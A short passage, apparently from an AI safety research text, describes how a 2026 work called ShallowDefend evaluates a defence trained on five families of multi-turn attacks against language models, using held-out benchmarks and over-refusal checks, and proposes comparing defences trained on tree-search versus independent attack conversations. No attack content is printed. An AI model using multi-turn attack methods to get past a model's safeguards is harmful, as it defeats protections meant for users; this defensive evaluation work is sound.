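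*ShallowDefend* (2026) uses a stricter test. It trains a defence on five families of multi-turn attack, then tests it on three multi-turn benchmarks not used in training and on two sets of prompts that check whether the model refuses legitimate requests. Running the same tests on two defences, one trained on tree-search conversations and the other on an equal number of independent conversations, would show whether tree search had found a broader range of failures.
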